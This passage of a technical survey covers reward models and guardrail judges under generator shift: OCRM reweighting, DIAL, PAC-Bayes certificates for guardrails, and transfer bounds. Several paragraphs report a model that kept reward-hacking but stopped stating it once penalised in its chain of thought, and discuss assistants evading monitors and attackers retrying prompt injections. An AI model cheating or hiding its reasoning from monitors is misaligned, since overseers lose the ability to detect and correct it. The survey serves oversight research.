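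$$L_i(\tilde\theta) - L_i(\theta^*) \leq 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well the model class could fit random labels on $N$ examples. For many standard classes it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the second term does. The largest weight, $W$, multiplies both terms, so offsetting a tenfold increase in $W$ takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The bound also doesn't show how good $\theta^*$ is, or whether reinforcement learning will find the best generator.

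### Weights over long texts

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). Small differences per token therefore multiply into enormous differences per response. If $G_i$ gives every token of a 106-token response a probability 5% higher than $G_1$ does, the whole response is about 176 times as likely, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 31,000. (The chatbot experiments with OCRM used responses of up to 106 tokens.)

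When weights are this uneven, only a few pairs have much influence. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio for each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical token is about 20% more or less likely than before. By a standard approximation, $N$ weighted pairs of 106-token responses then carry roughly as much information as $N e^{-8.5}$ equally weighted pairs. The 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues had would be equivalent to about 58 equally weighted pairs, or about 56,000 if the responses were 20 tokens long.

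To reduce the variance, Ackermann and colleagues first replaced the denominator of the ratio with a mixture, 90% from the old generator and 10% from the current one, so that no ratio can exceed 10. They then raised the ratio to the power $\eta = 0.001$, which makes the largest possible weight $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that the current generator is a million times less likely to write than the old one still has a weight of 0.986.

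Flattening the weights this much removes nearly all of the correction along with the variance. Even with unlimited data, the reward model would approach the best one for a distribution very close to $G_1$'s. The error bound assumes the full weights, so it doesn't cover the flattened version used in the language-model experiments. Ackermann and colleagues tried exponents up to 0.03, and even that largest exponent reduces a weight of 31,000 to about 1.4. Win rates varied between 70% and 74% with no clear trend.

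Full weights did work in a small demonstration where each "response" was a point on a plane. The reward model was a tiny neural network, accurate near the starting generator's points but not further away. With standard training, the generator improved for a while and then got worse, but with reweighting it came close to the optimum in three stages.

### What OCRM achieved

The language-model experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot replies. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, which labelled the comparisons and judged the final results. The table gives win rates, the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the generator's response to a reference response.

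| Task | Generator | Before training on preferences | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
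| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

With three stages, OCRM beat standard reinforcement learning by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 points on chatbot replies. Two-stage OCRM also did better on summaries with 200,000 samples than the standard method did with 300,000, so longer training doesn't explain the gain on summaries. But only the first row averages several runs (three, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 4.5 points), so the chatbot differences could be chance. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model for both labelling and evaluation, the win rate for summaries still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

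Reweighting probably did not produce most of this gain. Ackermann and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries. Standard reinforcement learning reached 59.6%. Keeping the original reward model but moving the reference point for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference point was therefore enough to get most of the two-stage improvement, without retraining the reward model. None of these runs combined a moving reference point with a reward model retrained on equal weights, which would have directly tested what the weights add.

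Tuning the penalty improved standard reinforcement learning, but it still performed worse than OCRM, even though weakening the penalty, like moving the reference point, lets the generator drift further from $G_1$.

Retraining the reward model more frequently made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because each retraining also resets the part of the algorithm that predicts future scores, which then takes time to become accurate again. The method adds a modest amount of training time, with a three-stage run taking 653 minutes compared with 549 for standard training.

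Ackermann and colleagues also compared OCRM with Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which retrains the reward model on the current generator's responses but uses synthetic preference labels. In their version, the generator writes ten responses to a prompt, a second model groups those that mean the same thing, and a response from the largest group is labelled as preferred. This version did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons. Frequent responses aren't necessarily good, and if the generator has been trained on a faulty reward model, some may be frequent because the reward model overrates them. Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation of RLP, so the original might do better.

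### Making old and new outputs look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, which also needs no new labels. It uses labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled text from another, and the unlabelled text could be the current generator's responses. DIAL needs samples of those responses, whereas OCRM needs only the original responses and their probabilities under both generators.

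A reward model turns a prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and then calculates a score from it. DIAL adds a critic, which learns to tell embeddings of old text from embeddings of new text. The language model that produces the embeddings learns to make them harder for the critic to tell apart, while also learning to predict the preferences in the labelled data. If this succeeds, old and new text have similar embeddings, and a scoring rule learned on the old text should also work on the new.

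The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a density ratio, this distance is meaningful even if the old generator could never have written the new responses. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \leq \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2} K\, W_1(\mu_{\text{old}}, \mu_{\text{new}}),$$

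where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's expected disagreement with the true preferences, $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the two distributions of text, and $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change as the input changes.

Such a bound can hold only if the true preferences also change gradually between similar texts. Otherwise two nearly identical texts, such as a valid proof and a copy with one wrong sign, could have opposite verdicts, and a small distance would guarantee nothing. Matching the distributions can also do harm if the new generator writes a different share of good responses, because some good new responses may then get the same embeddings as bad old ones.

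Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2b. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labels came from tidy text and the test from ordinary internet posts. In the hardest test, where the labels were for short arguments and the test used whole student essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556. This was no better than simpler methods, while a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855. None of these tests involved a generator learning to raise the reward model's scores. Such a generator's outputs would keep changing, so the alignment would need repeating throughout training.

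### When the labels themselves go out of date

Both methods assume that the old labels are still correct. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a case where many of them stopped applying. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, in a separate role called the observer, to answer questions about its own behaviour as the ordinary assistant, such as which phrase it would begin with or what tone an earlier reply had taken. The training labels described the original assistant, but the two roles share weights, so training the observer also changed the assistant.

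To guard against this, the researchers regularly trained the assistant to imitate its original outputs. They then collected five new responses to each of 120 training prompts and checked whether the old labels still fitted. Only 70% of the labels predicting the assistant's behaviour still fitted, and 34% of those describing a particular reply. The new responses were also shorter. Some of the mismatch is probably due to random variation, since a label written for one reply may not fit another from the same model. There is no comparable figure for fresh replies from the original assistant.

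The outdated labels hardly affected the observer's accuracy. On five tests of how well it detects problems such as flattery and cheating, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.907 for the original assistant and 0.899 for the changed one. But nobody had trained the changed assistant to evade the observer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports as a training signal because the assistant could learn to do so.

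### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Evasion is a particular concern for judges that read a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, with suitable instructions, was very effective at spotting cheating in a more advanced model's reasoning during training. In March 2025, Landymore's *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* reported that when OpenAI then penalised the model for stating its intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped saying so.

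Reweighting old examples would not repair a monitor after this kind of training, because the correct verdict on the same text may have changed. An innocent-looking plan that used to come before honest work may now come before cheating, but the old labels would still train the monitor to classify it as honest. Training a new monitor on fresh labels might not help either if the reasoning no longer contains any sign of the cheating. Overseers would then have to look at the model's actions instead.

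Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to its Gemini 4 Argon safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use the monitors' findings to fix training tasks that reward cheating. Even without a direct penalty, monitoring is getting harder, and thezvi suggests that some indirect pressure may be contributing. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment newsletter (gdmalignment, 2026), mentions a framework for working out when developers can train on written reasoning without making it much less readable.

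## What error guarantee can be given while the generator stays the same?

A generator changes throughout training, so an error rate measured at one stage may not hold at the next. If the developer freezes the generator, they can use a labelled sample of its outputs to compute a certificate, an upper bound on judge risk that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. This means that if many developers each drew their own sample and computed a 95% certificate, no more than about 5% would get a bound below the true risk.

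### Testing on held-out examples

The simplest method is to keep some labelled examples out of the judge's training and count its errors on them. Let $m$ be the number of held-out examples, $\hat R$ the share that the judge gets wrong, and $\beta$ the acceptable probability of failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$R_G(h) \leq \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}.$$

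Suppose a judge makes 79 errors on 792 examples, an error rate of just under 10%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, so the certificate is 14.3%.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it ignores the fact that an error rate near 10% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. If every verdict is either right or wrong, the number of errors $k$ follows a binomial distribution, and a computer can find the highest error rate that is still compatible with the sample:

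$$\bar e(m, k, \beta) = \max\left\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} p^i (1-p)^{m-i} \geq \beta \right\}.$$

For 79 errors in a sample of 792, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true error rate is 11.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of that size would contain 79 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) traces the bound's use for testing classifiers to a 2005 tutorial by Langford.

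The Chernoff bound lies between these two and also works for losses that take values between 0 and 1, such as the Brier loss. As Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, state it, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R, R_G(h)) \leq \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(q,p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

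The function $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ measures how far apart two error rates are. The certificate, 12.8% in the example, is the largest $R_G(h)$ that satisfies the inequality.

None of these bounds depends on how the developer built the judge, so they also work for a prompted model whose weights are secret.

However, overall error may be the wrong thing to certify. If only 1% of a generator's replies are unsafe, a guardrail that calls everything safe has an overall error of 1% but misses every unsafe reply. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the missed-attack rate, the share of harmful inputs that a prompted guardrail lets through. Only harmful examples count towards the sample size. Certifying a rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take at least 299 of them, even if the guardrail caught them all.

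### Choosing among several judges

If a developer tries 20 prompts on the held-out examples and keeps the best one, that prompt was probably partly lucky on that sample. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\beta$ by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 bounds then fails with probability at most 0.25%, so the chance that any of them fails is still at most 5%. For a chosen prompt with 79 errors in 792 examples, the binomial bound rises from 11.9% to 13.3%.

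Jawad and colleagues used this correction to choose prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini guardrails. An optimiser wrote 20 candidate prompts using separate training data. The method discarded any prompt whose certified missed-attack rate was above a set limit, then picked the remaining prompt that let through the most harmless inputs. In tests on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, the method found a certifiable prompt in 8 of 12 settings. On fresh test data, every chosen prompt's missed-attack rate stayed within its limit.

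A second version of the method rewrote prompts in response to earlier certification results. This would normally invalidate the bound, because each result reveals something about the held-out examples. To keep the bound valid, Jawad and colleagues released only coarse results and applied a stricter confidence level as the checks accumulated. This version found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings, but a tight limit on missed attacks could mean blocking many more harmless inputs. On one benchmark, lowering the permitted missed-attack rate from 30% to 10% cut the share of harmless inputs that GPT-4o-mini let through from 86% to 58%.

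### Why training data can certify a judge

Fine-tuning also chooses among candidate judges, but there are far too many to give each one an equal share of $\beta$. The shares don't have to be equal, though. Before seeing the labels, a developer can give each possible judge $h$ a share $P(h)$, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. Applying the Chernoff bound to each judge with failure probability $\beta P(h)$ gives

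$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h), R_G(h)) \leq \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\beta)}{n},$$

where $\hat R_S(h)$ is the judge's error rate on the sample $S$ of $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\beta$, this inequality holds for all possible judges at once. It therefore holds for whichever judge training selects, even if training used the same $n$ examples.

To get a useful bound, the developer has to give a large share to the judge that training will eventually choose. One way is to favour judges with short descriptions. If a judge with a $K$-bit description gets a share of $2^{-K}$, then $\ln(1/P(h)) = K \ln 2$, so each bit adds about 0.69 to the numerator. Relatively few judges have short descriptions, so none of them is likely to fit the sample much better than it fits new data, whereas so many have long descriptions that some will fit the sample well by chance.

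This is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), with the shares $P(h)$ as the prior. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used compression to get the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) also used a prior that favours models with short compressed descriptions. Both papers bounded a model's own errors in predicting text, whereas Lamb and colleagues bound a judge's errors on another model's outputs.

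### The certificate

A guardrail model has billions of weights, so a full description would be far too long. Lamb and colleagues describe only what fine-tuning changed. Everything fixed before the labelled sample was drawn belongs to a decoder $M$, which includes the original guardrail model and the program that unpacks the description. The decoder adds nothing to the bound.

The prior is

$$P(h) = \frac{2^{-K(h \mid M)}}{Z},$$

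where $K(h \mid M)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program from which $M$ can reconstruct the judge, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that the decoder can tell where each one ends. No general algorithm can compute $K$, but any working description gives an upper limit on it. If the compressed file for the learned change has $|h|$ bits, a self-delimiting version also has to record that length. The resulting complexity term is

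$$\kappa(h) = \Big(|h| + \lfloor \log_2 |h| \rfloor + 2\big\lfloor \log_2(\lfloor \log_2 |h| \rfloor + 1) \big\rfloor + 1\Big) \ln 2,$$

where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. For an 80-bit file, the total is $80 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 91$ bits, so $\kappa(h)$ is 63.1.

With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the sample, every judge in the class then satisfies

$$R_G(h) \leq \inf_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \frac{1}{1 - e^{-\lambda/n}} \left[ 1 - \exp\left( -\frac{\lambda \hat R_S(h) + \kappa(h) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n} \right) \right] \right\}.$$

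$R_G(h)$ is the judge's risk on new outputs of the generator $G$, $\hat R_S(h)$ is its average loss on the training sample, and $n$ is the size of that sample. Lamb and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 throughout. The inequality holds for all positive values of the free parameter $\lambda$ at once, so the developer can use the one that gives the lowest bound (the infimum, written $\inf$) without adding a penalty for the choice.

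An equivalent form looks more like the Chernoff bound. The certificate is the largest $R_G(h)$ for which

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h), R_G(h)) \leq \frac{\kappa(h) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}.$$

For a judge with an 80-bit description, 10% training error and 792 examples, the logarithm is 6.7 and the numerator is 69.8. Dividing by 792 gives 0.088, and the certificate is 26.9%. With 300,567 examples, the numerator rises to 72.7, but the quotient falls to 0.00024 and the certificate falls to 10.7%.

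The term $2 + \sqrt{2n}$ appears because the underlying theorem also covers judges picked at random from a learned distribution. For a single fixed judge, the simpler inequality with shares $P(h)$ gives 26.3% in the smaller example, so the extra generality loosens the bound only slightly. The bound from earlier work on language models, which has the same form as Hoeffding's, would give 30.4%.

### Fitting a learned change into 80 bits

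Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the smallest version (rank 1) trains 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. A model has many such matrices, so describing a LoRA update still takes hundreds of thousands of bits or more.

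More compact versions fix most of the added matrices in advance. In the one that Lamb and colleagues build on, the product $BA$ gives way to

$$U \Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W_0$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which all the adapted matrices in a layer share. With $u = 1$, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has only 32 numbers to train, one for each of its 32 layers.

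Quantisation then rounds these numbers so that each takes only a few bits. At 2 bits, each number becomes $-s$, 0 or $s$, where $s$ is a stored scale. The usual approach stores a separate 16-bit scale for every layer, so the 32 trained numbers take 64 bits and their scales take 512, or 576 in total. LoRA-GT, introduced by Lamb and colleagues, uses a single scale for the whole model, which reduces the total to $64 + 16 = 80$ bits. Fine-tuning then means choosing whether to apply, reverse or omit a fixed adjustment in each layer, and choosing one strength for all the adjustments.

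With 792 examples and 10% training error, an 80-bit description would give a certificate of 26.9%, while a 576-bit description would give one of 58.8%, which is worse than a coin toss. The description lengths used for the certificates in the experiments also include a few extra bits, for example to record the random seed and the configuration the researchers chose.

Rounding this coarsely can change the judge's verdicts. If the scale is just large enough to represent the largest number without cutting it off, any number less than a third of that size becomes zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore also tried smaller scales, which reduced the rounding error at 2 bits by 11% on average.

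### Results for five guardrails

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They used the four safety benchmarks described earlier and certified both the error rate and the Brier risk, which makes 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. The table shows the range over the five models, with test errors measured after quantisation.

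| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT error certificate | LoRA-GT Brier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 0.307–0.337 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 0.142–0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 0.129–0.160 |

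LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 cases. Ordinary LoRA's certificates were always vacuous, even with more data. One of its descriptions for the smaller Llama Guard took almost 2 million bits. Even on BeaverTails, that adds about 4.6 per example to the right-hand side of the inequality, which puts the bound above 99%, whereas an 80-bit description adds 0.0002.

The size of the guardrail mattered less than the length of the description. On BeaverTails, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the tightest certificate (16.9%), but the 0.6-billion version was close at 17.4%. With so much data, the certificates are only about 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points above the test errors, so lowering them much further would require a more accurate judge.

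The best level of rounding also depended on the amount of data. On average, 2 bits per number gave the tightest LoRA-GT certificates on the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits on the two large ones. With many examples, saving a few bits hardly changes the bound, so coarser rounding isn't worth the extra errors.

On the small benchmarks, LoRA-GT loses more accuracy than Lamb and colleagues suggest when they describe the loss as generally slight. On Egida, the average test error rises from 9.9% with LoRA to 16.9% with LoRA-GT, so the judge with the useful certificate makes about 70% more mistakes. The comparison somewhat favours LoRA, because the researchers reported the LoRA configuration with the lowest test error and the LoRA-GT configuration with the tightest certificate. Egida's test set has only 196 examples, so each figure is uncertain by 2 to 3 percentage points. Still, LoRA-GT had the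 higher test error in every comparison in the table.

### What the Brier certificates guarantee

A Brier certificate covers the probabilities a judge outputs as well as its final verdicts. This is useful when a system acts on those probabilities, for instance by passing uncertain cases to a person.

Lamb and colleagues call all the LoRA-GT certificates non-vacuous, but a Brier bound below 1 can still guarantee very little. A judge that ignores its input and always states a probability of 0.5 has a Brier risk of exactly 0.25. All five certificates on Egida are above 0.25, as is one of the five on OpenAI Moderation. The certificates on the two larger benchmarks are all below 0.25.

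The Brier risk also limits how badly calibrated a judge can be, because it is never lower than the average squared gap between the judge's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. But the limit is loose, since even the best certificate on BeaverTails, 0.129, allows a typical gap of about 0.36. A developer who needs well-calibrated probabilities should therefore measure calibration directly.

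### Would a held-out test be better?

A held-out test gives a much tighter bound than the PAC-Bayes certificate for the same number of examples and the same error rate. With 792 examples and 10% error, the binomial bound is 11.9% and the Hoeffding bound is 14.3%, compared with 26.9% for the certificate. Lamb and colleagues reply that this comparison assumes 792 additional labels. A developer who has only 792 in total must hold some out of training, which may produce a worse judge.

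A small held-out set is enough to overcome this advantage, though. The Chernoff bound and the certificate have the same form, so in the worked example they are equal when

$$m = \frac{n \ln(1/\beta)}{\kappa(h) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}} = \frac{792 \times 3.0}{69.8} \approx 34.$$

Holding out 34 examples, about 4% of the total, would give the same guarantee if the error rate stayed at 10%. Holding out 79 examples and finding 8 errors would give a binomial upper bound of 17.5% on the error rate. The certificate would be the better choice only if losing those 79 examples harmed training a great deal.

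Lamb and colleagues compared the PAC-Bayes certificate with held-out bounds, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. The certificate was tighter when the held-out share was very small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. But 0.1% of Egida is about one example, so a large advantage there is not surprising. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificate at around 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. They used the Chernoff form for the held-out bounds, and the binomial form would have been slightly tighter.

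Holding out data also lets the developer use a more accurate judge. On Egida's 196 test examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard made 19 errors after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA. This gives a binomial bound of about 16% on its error rate, even after correcting for the choice of the best of six LoRA configurations. The LoRA-GT version of the same model made 31 errors and has a PAC-Bayes certificate of 36.0%. The held-out bound uses 196 extra labels, but adding them to the LoRA-GT training sample would probably have lowered its certificate by only a few percentage points.

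Lamb and colleagues also object that held-out bounds ignore complexity, so a judge that takes a thousand bits to describe gets the same guarantee as one that takes a million if both make the same number of errors. This matters to a researcher who wants to know why some judges generalise better than others. But for a developer who only needs to know how often a particular judge errs, equal results on fresh examples are a good reason to give both judges the same guarantee.

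The case for using all the data in training is strongest when labels are extremely scarce. On simple artificial tasks with about 30 to 60 examples, Foong and colleagues compared this approach, using PAC-Bayes bounds, with holding out a test set. Held-out binomial bounds gave the tightest guarantees overall, but a classifier trained on 40% of the data, with the rest held out for testing, had roughly twice the true error of its PAC-Bayes counterpart.

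With several hundred examples, holding some out of training may do much less harm. In one comparison using the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues chose LoRA-GT configurations either by their certificates or by their errors on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test error was 21.7% with certificates and 20.9% with held-out data, so holding out a tenth caused no visible harm. A held-out test therefore looks like the better choice for most developers with a few hundred labels. The PAC-Bayes certificate is more attractive when training can't spare even a few dozen labels.

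### Repeated and disputed labels

Both kinds of bound assume that the examples are independent draws, which is not a good fit for BeaverTails. The dataset's 333,963 labelled rows contain only 99,734 different prompt-response pairs, from 16,851 prompts (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *BeaverTails*). Most pairs appear several times with labels from different annotators, so the 300,567 training rows carry less information than the same number of independent examples. If each prompt counted as one observation, the training set would have roughly 15,000 observations, and the certificate in the worked example would rise from 10.7% to about 13%. The published BeaverTails certificates are probably too low for the same reason.

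Annotator disagreement also affects what the certificate means. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a reply was safe. If each annotator independently chose the wrong label for 10% of replies, two annotators would agree 82% of the time. A perfect judge would then still have a measured error of 10%. Some of ordinary LoRA's 14% error on BeaverTails may therefore come from wrong labels.

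Egida's labels are uncertain too. Lamb and colleagues describe them as the majority vote of five annotators, but *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that three of the five annotators labelled each response. The three agreed 75.48% of the time, excluding responses marked "uncertain". A certificate based on these labels bounds how often the judge disagrees with this labelling process, which may differ from how often it is wrong about safety.

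The PAC-Bayes certificate also requires that the original guardrail model not depend on the labelled sample. If its earlier training data included the benchmark, the model may already contain information about the labels that the description length leaves out. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but all four benchmarks are public, so a developer would be safer using newly collected examples.

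### What has to stay fixed

A certificate from Lamb and colleagues holds only while the generator's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution stay the same. Ji and colleagues generated the original BeaverTails replies with Alpaca-7B at an unusually high temperature of 1.5. A service running the same model at a lower temperature would produce a different distribution of replies, so the BeaverTails certificates would not apply to it.

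The judge must stay fixed too. Jawad and colleagues warn that changing the judge model can invalidate a certificate. This matters to developers who rent a judge from another company, because if that company updates the model, the old test results come from a judge that is no longer in use.

Attackers can change the prompt distribution while the generator and judge stay the same. A certificate for single attempts does not cover an attacker who rewords a request until one version gets through. Jawad and colleagues simulated this with up to 100 attempts per attack. A judge prompt from a standard optimiser missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test, but 80% once the attacker had 40 attempts. The judge prompt certified to miss at most 10% of attacks missed no more than 7%, even with 100 attempts. This test result is encouraging, but the certificate did not guarantee it.

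When the generator changes, the developer needs a new labelled sample to get a new certificate of this kind. Applying the old bound to the new generator would require further assumptions about how the two generators differ. Lamb and colleagues point out that recomputing the certificate for an existing judge takes only one pass over the new sample, though people still have to label it.

If the developer keeps the same judge, a held-out bound is a better choice for the new sample than the PAC-Bayes certificate. The judge was finished before the new generator's outputs were collected, so all of them count as held-out examples. The bound therefore needs no complexity term, and 79 errors on 792 new outputs would give a bound of 11.9% instead of 26.9%. Only a developer who also retrains the judge on the new labels has to choose again between holding some of them out and accepting a complexity term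 that grows with the length of the judge's description.

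## How much of a guarantee carries over to a new generator?

A developer who replaces generator A with generator B may have a good certificate for A and plenty of outputs from B, but no labels for those outputs. The old certificate can still support some guarantee for B if the developer knows how far B differs from A. The strength of that guarantee depends on how the developer measures the difference.

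### Adding the distance between the generators

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P_A, P_B) = \sup_{E} \big|P_B(E) - P_A(E)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{x,y} \big|P_B(x,y) - P_A(x,y)\big|.$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two generator-induced distributions. The judge's error set is one of the sets $E$, and its probability is the judge's risk, so

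$$R_B(h) \leq R_A(h) + d_{\text{TV}}(P_A, P_B).$$

In the worked example, 50% of A's answers are correct, 45% are obviously wrong and 5% are subtly wrong. For B, the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 35 percentage points. The judge errs on 7.3% of A's answers, so adding 35 points gives a bound of about 42% for B, while its actual error rate on B is 15.9%. A developer who had only a certificate that the judge errs on at most 10% of A's answers would start from 10% instead and get a bound of 45%.

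The derivation assumes that the correct verdict on each prompt-response pair stays the same. If it can change, the bound needs another term for the average difference between the old and new correct verdicts, as in Tian's (2024) *Lecture 2*. A more practical weakness is that the distance does not depend on the judge, so even a judge that made no errors on A would get a bound of 35% on B.

### Multiplying by the largest density ratio

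Let $w(x,y) = P_B(x,y)/P_A(x,y)$ be the density ratio, and suppose that it never exceeds $W$. Reweighting A's outputs then gives

$$R_B(h) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x,y), z^*(x,y))\big] \leq W\, R_A(h).$$

B writes subtly wrong answers four times as often as A, and no other kind of answer has a higher ratio, so the bound is 4 × 7.3%, or about 29%. The bound is proportional to the judge's risk on A, so it is lower for a better judge. With a risk of 1% on A, the limit on B would be 4%, compared with 36% from the distance bound. The ratio bound requires coverage as well as unchanged verdicts, because $W$ is infinite if B can write a single response that A cannot.

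Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average of the ratios instead of the maximum. They bound the average error of a reward model's scores under a new generator, and the same step applied to 0-1 loss gives

$$R_B(h) \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_A[w^2]}\,\sqrt{R_A(h)}.$$

For A and B, this is 1.34 × 0.27, or 36%. A few rare responses with huge ratios raise this bound less than the previous one, but the square root makes it weak for accurate judges (a 1% risk on A gives a bound of 13% on B). Tang and colleagues also write the first factor as a product of one part for changed prompts and one for the changed generator, which helps a developer see which change is responsible for a poor bound.

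Someone who knew the full mix of answers could get a tighter bound than any of these. In the worst case consistent with a 7.3% risk on A, the judge gets every subtly wrong answer wrong, which accounts for 5 of the 7.3 points and adds 20 points to the risk on B. The other 2.3 points come from correct answers, where the ratio is 1.4, so they add about 3.2 points on B, for a total of 23.2%. The remaining gap to 15.9% comes from not knowing which answers the judge gets wrong.

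### Counting only the differences that judges can detect

Total variation counts every difference between two generators, including differences that no judge under consideration would react to. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, count only differences that affect how often two judges in a class $\mathcal{H}$ disagree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_A, P_B) = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|P_B(h \neq h') - P_A(h \neq h')\big|.$$

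Their bound is

$$R_B(h) \leq R_A(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_A, P_B) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_A(h') + R_B(h')\big].$$

The joint-error term $\lambda$ is the combined risk of the one judge, $h^*$, that does best on both generators together. The proof takes three steps:

1. If $h$ is wrong about one of B's outputs, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two judges disagree. So $R_B(h) \leq R_B(h^*) + P_B(h \neq h^*)$.
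2. Replacing B's outputs with A's changes the rate of disagreement by at most the divergence term.
3. On A's outputs, the judges can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $P_A(h \neq h^*) \leq R_A(h) + R_A(h^*)$.

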